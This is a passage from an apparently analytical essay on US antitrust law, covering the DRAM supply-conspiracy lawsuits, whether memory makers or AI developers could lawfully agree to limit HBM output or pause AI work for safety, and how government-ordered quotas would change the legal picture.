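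The alleged cuts were limits on growth. The companies increased supply by 15 to 20 per cent while they expected demand to grow by 20 to 25 per cent. That was no defence, because an agreement to grow more slowly restricts output just as an agreement to shrink does. But White thought the scheme was simple enough for each company to have followed it without an agreement, which hurt the plaintiffs' case.

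In *Jones v. Micron Technology Inc.*, Judge White of the Northern District of California dismissed the first complaint in 2019 and an amended one in November 2020. Both times he accepted that the companies had restrained supply in parallel but found too little to suggest an agreement. In the second ruling, he did accept that buyers of finished devices could have paid for a DRAM overcharge, a point the first complaint had failed to establish, because memory is a separate component, makes up 5 to 25 per cent of a device's component costs, and moves in price with the device. Buyers of AI servers could argue the same about HBM.

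The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, affirmed the dismissal on 7 March 2022, as Micron's law firm Simpson Thacher (2022) announced. The court concluded that the companies' conduct was "more likely explained by lawful, unchoreographed free-market behavior", according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron sued over alleged DRAM price fixing*.

The plaintiffs relied heavily on what executives told investors. In March 2016 a Micron executive said that the company would be "foolish" to cut capacity first, but that it was not focused on market share. Samsung later told investors that it would refrain from "fighting on volume". The plaintiffs read Micron's remarks as an invitation and Samsung's as an acceptance. White pointed out that executives had often been answering analysts' questions, and would have discussed supply in much the same way without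 a conspiracy. Micron's executives also repeatedly said that they were guessing. One of them said they would love to report that competitors had "sent us a memo". The Ninth Circuit agreed that the statements were insufficient.

The plaintiffs also alleged that Samsung had leaked its plans for a price rise to an industry analyst, hoping that rivals would copy it. White replied that the plaintiffs had not shown that the rivals ever received the message, and that one company's attempt to start a conspiracy does not violate Section 1.

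Evidence of trade meetings helped the plaintiffs even less. A confidential witness said that employees of all three companies attended meetings of JEDEC, which sets technical standards for memory, six times a year and could discuss future volumes with competitors there. White answered that people who could talk did not necessarily do so, and wanted to know who had said what to whom, where and when. A later judge read the Ninth Circuit's ruling as almost forbidding trial courts to weigh trade meetings unless the plaintiffs identify what the companies exchanged.

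The plaintiffs had a stronger argument from self-interest. In a growing market, a company that holds back supply gives up sales and may lose customers permanently, so they argued that none of the three would have done so without a promise from the others. Under the Ninth Circuit's test, from an earlier case about musical instruments, the move must be so perilous without an advance agreement that no reasonable company would make it. White thought that the plaintiffs had undermined their own argument by alleging that Samsung cut supply alone in 2015. Samsung had evidently survived that cut, since it was still the market leader. In the example above, the producer that cuts first loses 25 out of 400 if nobody follows, which is hardly perilous.

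White reasoned similarly about the companies' earlier guilty pleas. They made a new conspiracy somewhat more likely, but they dated from a time when the market had more competitors. The number of DRAM makers had fallen from eleven in 2012 to three in 2018, and three companies need an explicit agreement less than eleven do. By this reasoning, the more concentrated an industry becomes, the harder it is to infer a conspiracy from its behaviour. Buyers of HBM who sued would face that difficulty from the start, because only three companies supply it.

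The Ninth Circuit refused to reconsider the case in May 2022, as reported in O'Melveny's *Full 9th Circ. Won't Review Antitrust Suit Against Chipmakers* (2022). The direct purchasers in a parallel suit then dropped their own appeal, according to O'Melveny's *Making History*. The companies won without any finding that they had acted independently.

The Ninth Circuit sometimes allows claims to proceed without direct evidence. In a later case about inductors, another electronic component, it found that a buyer had adequately alleged five plus factors, including invitations to collude. The decision is nonprecedential, as Hausfeld's *Recent Ninth Circuit decision illustrates what it takes* noted, so other courts need not follow it.

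### *Garciaguirre v. Samsung*

On 25 June 2026, fourteen individuals and three small computer businesses filed a class action, *Garciaguirre v. Samsung Electronics*, in the Northern District of California. Like the earlier plaintiffs, they are indirect purchasers. They want treble damages and a court order against the alleged conspiracy.

The plaintiffs allege that SK Hynix and Micron announced production cuts three weeks apart in late 2022, and that Samsung announced its own on 7 April 2023. The three companies then moved capacity from conventional DRAM to HBM and began to abandon DDR3 and DDR4, older generations of conventional memory. When prices soared, none of them meaningfully expanded conventional output. MLex's *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron accused in US of fixing DRAM prices* (2026) quotes the plaintiffs calling this "contrary to all economic and business logic".

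Press accounts differ on how fast prices rose. LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit* (2026), a detailed report on the judge's order, gives the alleged increase as 697 per cent over 18 months, which would raise the price of a $1 chip to almost $8. When the suit was filed, Tom's Hardware reported an increase of roughly 700 per cent over four years. The shorter period is more likely to be right, because TechSpot's *Samsung, Micron, and SK Hynix are accused of conspiring* (2026) put the rise since 2025 alone at more than fivefold. Both figures could be correct if prices were about the same at the start of each period.

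In September the companies asked the court to dismiss the complaint, arguing that it was "essentially a repackaged version" of the one that failed in 2022 (Vickers, *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron say US antitrust claims over DRAM repackaged*, 2026). Judge Noël Wise refused on 14 November. White had remarked that companies in such a market "watch each other like hawks". Wise described these three as "hawks flying in formation" (Tom's Hardware, *Judge denies motion to dismiss DRAM price-fixing lawsuit*, 2026).

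The table shows how Wise treated each allegation, as LitNews reported the order.

| Allegation | Did it help the plaintiffs? | Wise's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| All three signed long-term contracts for HBM, while Samsung and SK Hynix refused them to major buyers of conventional DRAM | Yes | It appears that no reasonable company would do this without a prior agreement |
| Micron announced in December 2025 that it would close Crucial, its 30-year-old consumer brand | Yes | The same |
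| Samsung and Micron delayed or halted new plants | Yes | Companies cannot easily reverse decisions about capacity |
| All three decided within one quarter of 2025 to stop making DDR4 | Yes | Customers still used DDR4 widely, and the companies gave no adequate reason |
| All three began asking customers near-identical questions in January 2026 | Yes, strongly | The AI boom had begun years earlier and did not explain the timing |
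| The shift to HBM, taken alone | No | HBM was already more profitable |
| Abandoning DDR3 | No | Micron kept producing it |
| Statements to investors | No | They resembled the statements in the earlier case |
| Meetings at industry conferences | No | The 2022 ruling left almost no room for them |
| A market with only three large sellers | Neutral | – |

Before the ruling, James (2026) wrote in *Inside the history of DRAM price-fixing lawsuits* that the plaintiffs were relying on HBM to prove their case. Wise, however, gave the HBM shift no weight by itself. The complaint survived because of specific decisions surrounding the shift, such as refusing contracts and halting construction, which the earlier plaintiffs could not cite.

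The ruling's treatment of timing is in tension with the earlier case. The companies argued that Samsung had cut production about four and a half months after SK Hynix and Micron, too late to count as acting in parallel. Wise held that the delay was not long enough to defeat the claim at this stage. White had also accepted that the 2016 cuts were parallel, but treated a gap of one quarter as a sign that SK Hynix and Micron were merely following Samsung. Cuts can be close enough in time to count as parallel and still leave time for one company to react to the others.

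Wise ruled only that the plaintiffs may continue. The judge had to assume their factual allegations were true, and the companies have not yet presented evidence. Their formal answers are due on 7 December 2026, and the first case management conference is set for 12 January 2027. The press had reported no further ruling by early December.

### Does AI demand explain the shortage?

The companies say that data centres want far more memory than anyone planned for, and that each company responded by making more of its most profitable products. This explains the move to HBM well, as Wise accepted, and explains at least part of the rise in prices.

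High prices alone cannot show whether producers conspired. Suppose demand in the imaginary market grows from P = 100 − Q to P = 140 − Q. Three producers acting independently would each raise output from 20 units to 30, and the price would rise only from 40 to 50. If they kept total output at 60, the price would rise to 80. A buyer paying 80 might suspect a conspiracy, but the price would be the same if the producers wanted to expand and had not yet had time to build the factories. A new DRAM plant costs tens of billions of dollars and takes years to complete, according to Tom's Hardware.

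The companies' decisions about new plants are therefore better evidence than their prices. Halting a plant already under construction when prices are at a record high is harder to explain than starting to build late. Wise compared these decisions with an old Ninth Circuit case in which oil companies had cut refining capacity that they could not quickly restore. But caution is also a plausible motive, since a plant begun in 2025 might open after the AI boom had ended and leave its owner with chips it couldn't sell. The Supreme Court made a similar point in *Twombly*, quoting a treatise that says companies "do not expand without limit".

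Several other allegations also have possible innocent explanations. A seller that expects prices to keep rising has good reason to refuse a long contract at today's price. When the plaintiffs sued, the investment bank Jefferies was forecasting that DRAM prices would rise by 40 to 50 per cent in the third quarter of 2026 and by another 30 to 40 per cent in the fourth, roughly doubling in total. Sellers could still have had reason to sign long contracts for HBM if its buyers were willing to pay for guaranteed supply. Even if Crucial was at its most profitable when Micron closed it, as the plaintiffs say, Micron could have earned more by selling the same chips to data centres if they were offering higher prices.

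The companies said they abandoned DDR4 because they feared Chinese competition. Wise set this explanation aside because it was not in the complaint, and a judge deciding a motion to dismiss generally cannot accept a defendant's version of events. The companies can raise it again after discovery. The Chinese producer CXMT's rapid growth supports it somewhat, but most of that growth came after the three companies had decided to abandon DDR4 in the spring of 2025. Fear of cheap competition also does not obviously explain why they stuck to the decision once prices had soared.

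AI demand is least helpful in explaining the questions to customers. In a shortage, any supplier might ask buyers how they intend to use the chips, to avoid selling to hoarders. That doesn't easily explain why three suppliers would separately choose almost the same questions in the same month. According to TechSpot, a customer noticed the resemblance, which suggests a possible innocent explanation. Customers received questionnaires from more than one supplier, so one of them could have shown a supplier what its rival was asking. The plaintiffs can now ask for drafts and emails, which should show whether the companies copied one another or worked together.

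The defence therefore explains why memory is scarce better than it explains why the three companies managed the scarcity in such similar ways. A boom also does not rule out a conspiracy. In the example, after demand grows, holding output at 60 raises the producers' combined profit from 2,700 to 3,600, so they would have a strong incentive to limit output even though demand made the market tight.

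### How a public cap would change the evidence

In *Twombly*, the Court quoted a treatise that distinguished conspiracy from "independent responses to common stimuli". A legal limit on output is a very clear example of a common stimulus. If a government ordered the three producers to make no more than 20 units each and all of them made 20, the order would fully explain their behaviour, so buyers could not build a case on the parallel cuts alone.

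The order would help the companies most if it were public. Wise would not consider the companies' fear of Chinese competition because it came from outside the complaint, but federal judges can take notice of a published law or regulation even on a motion to dismiss. A chipmaker could point to a published quota and ask for dismissal before discovery. If an official had instead privately telephoned each company and asked for restraint, the companies would probably have to prove the calls later, after years of expensive litigation. Publicity would also help under design A, in which a government only urges restraint. Each company could argue that it had heard the same speech and made its own decision, although that argument would fail if the companies had then agreed on how much to cut.

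A cap gives producers no reason to make much less than it allows. A producer allowed 20 units might aim for 19 to avoid exceeding its quota by accident, since the number of working chips from each wafer varies. But if all three producers made only 15, the cap would not explain the shortfall. Buyers would then be in roughly the same position as the plaintiffs in 2018, who could show parallel conduct but still needed plus factors.

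The quotas could even make those plus factors harder to find. In the first example, the producer that cut to 15 earned 375 if its rivals stayed at 20. Without a cap, the rivals would do better to expand to just under 22 units each, and the first producer would earn only 325. Quotas of 20 prevent that expansion, so cutting first would cost the producer 25 instead of 75. The smaller loss makes it more believable that the producer acted alone, so the cut is weaker evidence that the others had promised to follow. Three companies could gradually reduce output well below the legal limit, at their customers' expense, without making an agreement that a court could punish. A regulator could restore some of the risk of cutting first by taking unused quota from one producer and offering it to another.

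Parallel cuts in products outside the cap would be stronger evidence of an agreement. If a government capped only HBM, the producers would have spare capacity and an obvious use for it in conventional DRAM. They could no longer blame a shortage of conventional DRAM on a shift to HBM. If all three cut conventional output anyway, buyers would have a better case than the *Garciaguirre* plaintiffs have now, unless the producers could show that demand had fallen or that some technical obstacle prevented switching.

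Design B raises the opposite difficulty for producers. Suppose that demand has grown to P = 140 − Q, so that three producers acting independently would make 30 units each, or 90 in total. If a government then set only a total of 60, without specifying how much each producer had to cut, three companies deciding separately would be unlikely to keep producing exactly that amount. Output that matched the total quarter after quarter would itself suggest that they had agreed on how to divide it, and the meetings needed to reach that agreement would leave minutes, emails and witnesses. The producers could hardly deny the agreement, so they would have to defend it.

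## Whether safety can justify a producers' agreement without a mandate

Suppose SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron openly agreed, without any law requiring it, to make less HBM because they believed AI was advancing dangerously fast. An American court would almost certainly reject safety as a defence, even if the companies were sincere and right about the danger. Competitors have much more freedom to agree on how to make a product safe, provided each still decides for itself how much to sell and at what price.

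### The engineers who called price competition dangerous

The leading case concerned the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose code of ethics forbade members to bid against each other on price. A client had to choose an engineer first and negotiate the fee afterwards. When the government sued under Section 1, the society argued that engineers who had to undercut each other would do inferior work and endanger the public.

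In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the society's safety argument without deciding whether competitive bidding endangered the public. Under the rule of reason, a court may consider whether a restraint promotes or suppresses competition, but not whether competition is good for the industry, because Congress settled that question when it passed the Sherman Act. The Court called the society's argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" and added that exceptions for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the statute.

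Chipmakers would have a weaker argument than the engineers, who claimed that competition would make their own work worse. Nobody thinks that competition makes memory chips defective. The danger arises later, from what AI companies do with working chips.

In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, the antitrust scholar Felstead (2026) suggests that a court might look more kindly on a carefully monitored AI pause because a catastrophe would fall largely on people who had bought nothing from the companies involved. But a collapsing bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer, and the Court still rejected the engineers' safety defense in 1978. Harm to outsiders is a good reason for a government to regulate an industry, but a much weaker reason to let the industry's members decide privately how much to produce.

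### Other worthy causes

The Court was just as strict in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990). About a hundred lawyers in Washington, D.C., who defended people too poor to pay, had stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. They argued that better pay would mean better representation. The Court held that they had fixed prices, which was unlawful per se whatever the merits of their cause. City officials had sympathised with the lawyers, and the administrative judge who first heard the case had wanted to dismiss it partly for that reason. Chipmakers therefore could not rely on a politician's approval to protect an agreement to limit output.

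The lawyers also stood to gain from their boycott, as chipmakers would from a cap. In the earlier example, when three producers cut their combined output from 60 units to 45, each producer's profit rose from 400 to 525. Even if they gave the extra profit to charity, their customers would still have paid for it through higher prices.

In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the association that runs most American college sport defended its limits on what colleges could give student athletes. It asked for lenient treatment, arguing in part that it served education rather than profit. The Court unanimously refused, citing both earlier cases, and pointed out that the association could ask Congress for an exemption.

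The Court was willing to consider another of the association's arguments, that some viewers prefer amateur sport to professional sport. If so, the limits would preserve a distinct product and give consumers more choice, which benefits competition. The association still lost because the limits in dispute went further than that purpose required. Chipmakers would struggle to make the same argument, since a cap would make memory scarcer without changing the product. They might instead argue that an AI disaster would destroy demand for chips, so limiting output now would protect the market later. That argument is speculative, and almost any cartel in a risky industry could make it.

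A court would probably not consider these arguments from chipmakers. The college association received a full hearing under the rule of reason because teams must agree on some rules to play each other at all, whereas memory makers can produce chips without agreeing on anything. Felstead quotes an earlier college sports case, from 1984, in which the Court said that competitors' limits on output are "ordinarily condemned as a matter of law".

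### What competitors may agree on

The best case for voluntary cooperation is an agreement that does not limit output. For example, chipmakers could agree that every AI accelerator should contain a tamper-resistant component that reports its location, so that smuggled chips would be easier to find. Each company would still sell as many chips as it liked. A court would probably judge this agreement under the rule of reason, in three steps. Buyers would first have to show that the standard harmed competition. The producers could then show that it also helped competition, for instance by giving customers a feature they wanted and could compare across suppliers. Finally, the buyers could try to prove that a less restrictive standard would have achieved the same benefits.

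The standard might raise prices without being unlawful. In the imaginary market where demand is P = 100 − Q, suppose the component adds 4 to the unit cost of 20. Three producers acting independently would then make 19 units each instead of 20, and the price would rise from 40 to 43. Each producer's profit would fall from 400 to 361, which makes it easier to believe that they adopted the standard for safety. A cap would raise their profits, so a court would have good reason to suspect their motives.

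The same arithmetic shows why standards cannot replace a cap. To reduce output from 60 units to 45, a standard would have to raise the unit cost from 20 to 40. Producers would be unlikely to accept that voluntarily, and a court would question why a safety feature had to double the cost of making a chip.

Competitors can also abuse standards to keep out a rival. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, recruited people to join a private fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic conduit in its electrical code. The Supreme Court refused to shield them from antitrust liability, though it recognised that private standards can benefit competition when impartial experts set them under procedures that prevent such manipulation. If the three HBM makers wrote a standard that only they could meet,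 China's CXMT or a new entrant could raise the same complaint. An agreement not to sell to certain customers would be riskier, because courts sometimes condemn boycotts per se.

Antitrust specialists disagree about how far companies can go under this approach. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), an anonymous panel of experts considered whether AI companies should be allowed to coordinate a slowdown. One thought a standard-setting organisation might deal with safety within existing law. Another said industries had long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. A third argued that *Professional Engineers* may bar courts from weighing benefits other than to competition against harm to competition. Hardly any wanted Congress to pass an exemption, and the most common view was that guidance from the enforcement agencies would be enough.

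In September 2026 six AI developers signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight but does not limit output (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A chip industry accord on the same subjects would be much easier to defend than a production limit.

### The debate among AI developers

Most writing on antitrust and AI safety concerns companies that develop AI models, not chipmakers. An early study, Hua and Belfield's *AI & Antitrust* (2021), warned that some forms of cooperation researchers had proposed for developers could conflict with competition law. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett published *Coordinated Pausing*, which Felstead considers the most developed proposal of its kind. Under this proposal, developers would test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed,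 its developer would stop work on it and notify the others, who would stop work on similar models. Work would resume once the developers had investigated the danger and met agreed safety thresholds.

Felstead compares several versions of this scheme. The last column of the table adds the nearest equivalent for chipmakers.

| Version of the pause | Felstead's view of the antitrust risk | Equivalent for chipmakers |
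|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | Each company cuts output on its own |
| Each developer contracts separately with the same auditor, which tests models and triggers pauses | More defensible than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test still limits the others' output | Each company contracts with the same inspector, which decides when all must cut |
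| Developers formally commit to pause together | High, because a court might condemn the agreement per se | Companies agree on a cap |

A unilateral pause is legally the safest but also the least effective, since a developer that stops alone merely gives up its lead. Felstead points out that commitments, notifications, checks and penalties would all make a pause more reliable but also prove that an agreement existed. Having each company sign a separate contract with an auditor does not fully solve the problem, because a court could treat the contracts as a single agreement if each company signed only because it knew that the others were signing.

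Developers have complained for years that antitrust law discourages even modest cooperation. Anthropic has said that clearer rules would help establish whether developers can work together on safety standards, according to comments filed by the International Center for Law & Economics. Some of the best evidence concerns distillation, in which one company trains its model on the outputs of another's. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes testimony from the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The members had discussed how to detect distillation but not how to counter it "given existing antitrust concerns". The article supports a bill introduced in July 2026 that would protect some safety cooperation, and the developers also want the law to change. Their account is still believable, because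 a company's lawyers may advise against a conversation that a court would have allowed.

The dispute became much more public in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive called on developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of AI progress (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be "legally challenging" without government support, and asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption to start work.

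Six days after the essay appeared, subscribers to the companies' AI services sued. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reported their claim that the companies had agreed to slow down, largely on 12 September, when Amodei published the essay and the leaders of the other three publicly endorsed its proposals. The plaintiffs argue that a slower pace makes a paid subscription worth less. They do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

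The press had reported no ruling in the case by early December. Under *Twombly*, the plaintiffs will have to show that the public replies suggest an agreement to slow down, not just a shared opinion that slowing down would be wise. Executives' public remarks did not persuade judges in the DRAM supply cases, but those remarks were mostly answers to analysts' questions. An essay that proposes coordination, followed by three endorsements on the same day, looks more like an invitation and an acceptance. It is unclear what the companies would have accepted, since the essay left many details of the slowdown open.

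The companies' request for an antitrust exemption got little support in Washington. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said "there is no world" in which such powerful companies should receive one. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and permission to agree on limits (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), who are critics of the industry, called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

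Some lawyers think the companies need less help than they say. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing procedures leave more room for joint safety work than one would think from the debate over a waiver. That is probably true of work on testing methods and security standards, but it is harder to see how these procedures would protect an agreement to slow down.

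By November, Amodei was placing more weight on legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would include limits on how fast AI systems improve themselves, and announced steps Anthropic would take alone in the meantime. Neither the law nor those steps would require an agreement between competitors, and a company may lawfully ask the government to impose the company's preferred policy on everyone.

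### From models to chips

The legal objections to a pause apply more strongly to chipmakers. A court might hesitate over whether delaying an AI model restricts output, since customers can keep using the old model and the new one does not yet exist. But chips are easy to count, so if the three HBM makers agreed to produce 45 units instead of 60, the restriction would be clear.

A pause under *Coordinated Pausing* also has a definite cause and end. When one model fails a test, work on similar models stops until developers have dealt with the problem. A chip cap would limit every use of the chips, including medical research and weather forecasting, because of what a few buyers might do with them. The chipmakers could promise to lift the cap once AI became safer, but they would have no obvious way to judge when it had, and higher prices would give them a reason to keep the cap.

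Chipmakers would face less antitrust risk sharing security information than agreeing to limit output. They could probably warn each other about smuggling methods or a flaw in a security component, as AI companies want to warn each other about distillation. They would have to leave out prices, production plans and sales figures like those the DRAM cartel exchanged.

The argument that no company can slow down unless its rivals do too applies to both industries. But it would justify a cartel as easily as a safety pact, and *Professional Engineers* does not allow judges to distinguish the two by asking which has the better cause.

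### Business review letters and the missing guidelines

Companies can request a business review letter from the Justice Department to learn whether it would challenge a proposed arrangement. They describe the arrangement in writing and answer the department's questions. The department may say that it does not currently intend to challenge the arrangement, say that it might, or decline to give a view. The procedure covers only future conduct, so chipmakers would have to ask before they began. The request and the reply normally become public.

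A favourable letter is valuable protection against prosecution. The department can still change its mind, but its regulations say that it has never brought criminal charges against a company that obtained such a letter and had fully disclosed the facts. However, a letter does not grant immunity or bind the FTC, state attorneys general, foreign authorities or private plaintiffs. Nvidia could still sue an HBM maker for treble damages over an arrangement that the department had decided not to challenge.

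Just Security notes that reviews also often take months, which is too slow for researchers who have just discovered a dangerous flaw. But during the COVID-19 pandemic the department aimed to answer urgent requests within seven days, and in July 2020 it told six drug companies that it did not intend to challenge their plan to share information about manufacturing capacity for antibody treatments. The companies wanted to increase supply quickly and had promised not to exchange prices. Chipmakers proposing a location standard might get a similar response, but if they asked to reduce supply, they would be asking the department to approve a kind of agreement it normally prosecutes.

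The FTC offers a similar procedure for advisory opinions, but neither agency has current general guidance on cooperation between competitors. In December 2024, they withdrew the guidelines they had issued in 2000. The agencies said the withdrawal did not change how they would assess such cooperation, according to Morgan Lewis' *FTC and DOJ Withdraw Guidelines for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024), but companies now had to rely on case-by-case review. The agencies later opened a joint public inquiry into replacing the guidelines, and several organisations asked them to address AI safety. The agencies were still working on a new version in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and had not published one by early December.

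The old guidelines would not have helped the HBM makers much. They included a "safety zone" in which the agencies would not normally challenge a collaboration, but it covered only collaborations whose members together held no more than 20 per cent of the market, far below the HBM makers' combined share. It also excluded agreements that were unlawful per se. New guidelines could usefully explain which security standards and exchanges of information are acceptable. They could also say when the agencies would assess a pause under the rule of reason, as Felstead recommends. But guidelines state only how the agencies intend to act, and a court hearing a customer's claim could disagree.

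### When officials only ask

Governments sometimes request restraint without ordering it. In late 2026 the National Security Agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). Officials feared that AI might soon threaten the encryption protecting the internet. VandeHei (2026) wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that it was unclear whether every company had complied. In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced no pause but said they had restricted access to their findings.

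Two companies would not violate Section 1 if each stopped after a separate conversation with the agency, but the law would apply to a mutual promise to stop, even one made to please the government. If officials privately asked the three HBM makers to produce less, each would want to know whether its rivals would take the sales it gave up. A telephone call to find out could turn three lawful decisions into an unlawful agreement. The government could remove the need for that call by setting a binding limit for each company.

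## When a government order protects producers, and what they still may not do

Encouragement from officials does not protect chipmakers that agree to limit output, unless Congress authorised the arrangement. Chipmakers are much safer if a government sets each company's limit, since each can then obey without making an agreement with its rivals. But the protection covers only the limit, so companies that used a cap to fix prices or share out customers would be as liable as the DRAM cartel was.

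### Encouragement from officials is not enough

The nearest precedent for design A, in which producers agree on limits at a government's urging, comes from the American oil industry of the 1930s. Overproduction had pushed the price of crude oil as low as 10 cents a barrel. The oil companies could argue that limits served the public interest as well as their own, because low prices were forcing small wells to close, and many could never reopen. The small wells held about 40 per cent of the country's known reserves.

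The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 let an industry draw up a code of conduct. If the President approved the code, companies that followed it were exempt from antitrust law. The Secretary of the Interior administered the oil code. In July 1934 he wrote to Charles Arnott, a vice-president of Socony-Vacuum, "requesting and authorizing" him to set up committees that would settle local price wars and "stabilize the price level". More than fifty committees followed, and federal officials worked closely with them.

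At a meeting in January 1935, Arnott and other oil executives made initial plans for a scheme to buy up surplus petrol. Independent refiners with little storage had to sell their petrol as fast as they made it, at whatever price they could get. Each big oil company bought the surplus of particular refiners. These refiners sold on an open market that handled less than 5 per cent of the Midwest's petrol, but prices in the big companies' contracts with distributors followed the price on that market, so a modest amount of buying could raise prices across the region.

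In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the U.S. Supreme Court restored the companies' criminal convictions, which an appeals court had overturned. The Court held that the companies had no immunity even if officials had known of the buying scheme and "winked at" it. Congress had specified "the precise manner and method of securing immunity", which was approval under the Act, and the companies had never obtained that approval for the scheme. If an official's informal approval were enough, the Court reasoned, "virtual volunteers" would be making national policy in place of Congress.

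Even proper approval would have expired with the Act in June 1935, but the buying continued well into 1936. The Court treated a continuing conspiracy as one that its members renew every day. Chipmakers relying on a temporary exemption would therefore have to stop cooperating on the day it ended.

The Secretary's letter to Arnott was about price wars in general and did not approve the buying scheme. Chipmakers might get a more specific letter, such as one from the Secretary of Commerce endorsing an exact limit on HBM. By the Court's reasoning, that letter would not protect them either, unless a statute gave the Secretary power to exempt them. An administration that had asked for the limit would be unlikely to prosecute, but a later one might, and buyers could sue for treble damages in the meantime.

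### Orders that leave nothing to agree on

In June 1980, voters in Berkeley, California, passed a law that capped rents and gave a public board control of the ceilings. A group of landlords argued that this was citywide price fixing and conflicted with the Sherman Act. In *Fisher v. Berkeley* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the landlords would have broken the Act if they had agreed on those rents among themselves, even out of concern for their tenants. But the city had imposed the ceilings alone, so the Court found "no meeting of the minds". Section 1 of the Act forbids agreements, and people do not agree with each other or with the government just by obeying the same law.

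Design C, in which a government sets each producer's quota by binding rule, fits this reasoning well. If the Department of Commerce lawfully ordered each of the three HBM makers to produce no more than 20 units, none of them would need to speak to the others. Any of them could still ask for a larger quota, just as Berkeley's landlords could petition the board for a higher rent. The Court did not object to those petitions because the board was free to refuse them.

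Although *Fisher* concerned a city, its reasoning comes from the wording of Section 1 and should apply equally to a federal order. It should also protect a company that obeyed an order a court later struck down. In January 1935, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on shipping oil that producers had pumped in breach of state limits. A company that had simply complied with the ban would still have made no agreement with anyone.

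Justice Brennan dissented in *Fisher*, arguing that the city was compelling landlords to do what the Act forbids and that the result was effectively a combination. He worried more that cities would escape antitrust law without permission from Congress or their own states. That concern has little force against a cap that Congress has authorised, but it might appeal to a judge if the cap rested on a doubtful executive order.

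The protection disappears when the law lets private companies choose the restraint. New York required liquor shops to charge at least 12 per cent more than the wholesaler's official price for a single bottle. The wholesalers set this price themselves and could sell by the case for less. A wholesaler might list a bottle at $10 but sell the shops a case of twelve for $96, or $8 a bottle. Every shop would then have to charge at least $11.20, making 40 per cent on each bottle, and none could lawfully undercut the rest. One shop lost its licence for ten days after selling two bottles below the minimum, at 18 per cent above what it had paid. In *324 Liquor Corp. v. Duffy* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the shop, holding that New York's system conflicted with Section 1.

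In *Fisher* the Court called a restraint "hybrid" when private companies make the decision and the state enforces it. A chip quota would be a hybrid if the three HBM makers negotiated their shares and the regulator approved whatever they submitted. The Court also warned that a scheme might be a disguised private conspiracy even where officials appeared to have complete control of the figures. That was implausible in Berkeley, where the landlords were suing to get rid of the rent ceilings. Chipmakers could profit from a cap, so a judge would have more reason to ask how officials set the quotas.

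A regulator could answer that question most easily if it had set the quotas by its own method, such as dividing them in proportion to past output that its inspectors had checked or auctioning them to the highest bidders. Bidders in an auction might be tempted to agree in advance who should win, as Elpida and its competitor did when they divided Sun's memory order.

### Dividing a total that the government has fixed

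Under design B, the government sets only the total and the producers agree on the shares. The closest real example is the Pacific whiting fishery. The Department of Commerce limits the catch each year and, in the 1990s, gave 34 per cent of it to companies whose ships both caught and processed the fish. Four companies held the licences. Each could catch as much as it liked until the group reached its limit, so they raced to catch the fish first.

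The four companies asked whether they could agree on how to divide their 34 per cent of the catch. The Justice Department (1997) said it had no objection. The government had already fixed the total catch, so an agreement on shares would not reduce it, and ending the race to catch fish would save money the companies were wasting on extra ships and equipment. The companies promised to limit only their fishing and, with narrow exceptions, not to discuss purchasing, processing, marketing or sales with each other.

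The same logic works for chips, at least in theory. Suppose demand is P = 140 − Q, three producers can together make 90 units a year, and the government caps their total output at 60. If each produces as fast as it can, they will use up the year's allowance by the end of August and leave their factories idle until January. If they agree to make 20 units each, they can run all year at a steady pace. Buyers get 60 units either way, at a price of 80.

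The Justice Department (2000) took the same view of a group of boats that wanted to divide their quota of Alaskan pollock. Congress had exempted such groups from antitrust law, so that letter is weaker support for companies without an exemption. The department had not relied on any exemption when it announced its whiting decision. *DOJ Approves Farmers' Collaboration To Euthanize Hogs* (Perlman, 2020) reported that the department also accepted joint control of supply in an emergency. When the pandemic closed meat plants, it saw no competition problem in hog farmers coordinating the killing of animals they could not sell. In each case, something outside the companies' control had already limited what they could sell.

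Processors turn most whiting into surimi, the fish paste used in imitation crab. Whiting supplied only about 4 per cent of the world's surimi, so the four companies could not have raised the price of surimi much by leaving fish in the sea. The HBM makers, by contrast, face almost no outside competition and could raise prices considerably by producing less than the government allowed. A meeting to divide the total would give them an opportunity to agree to do that.

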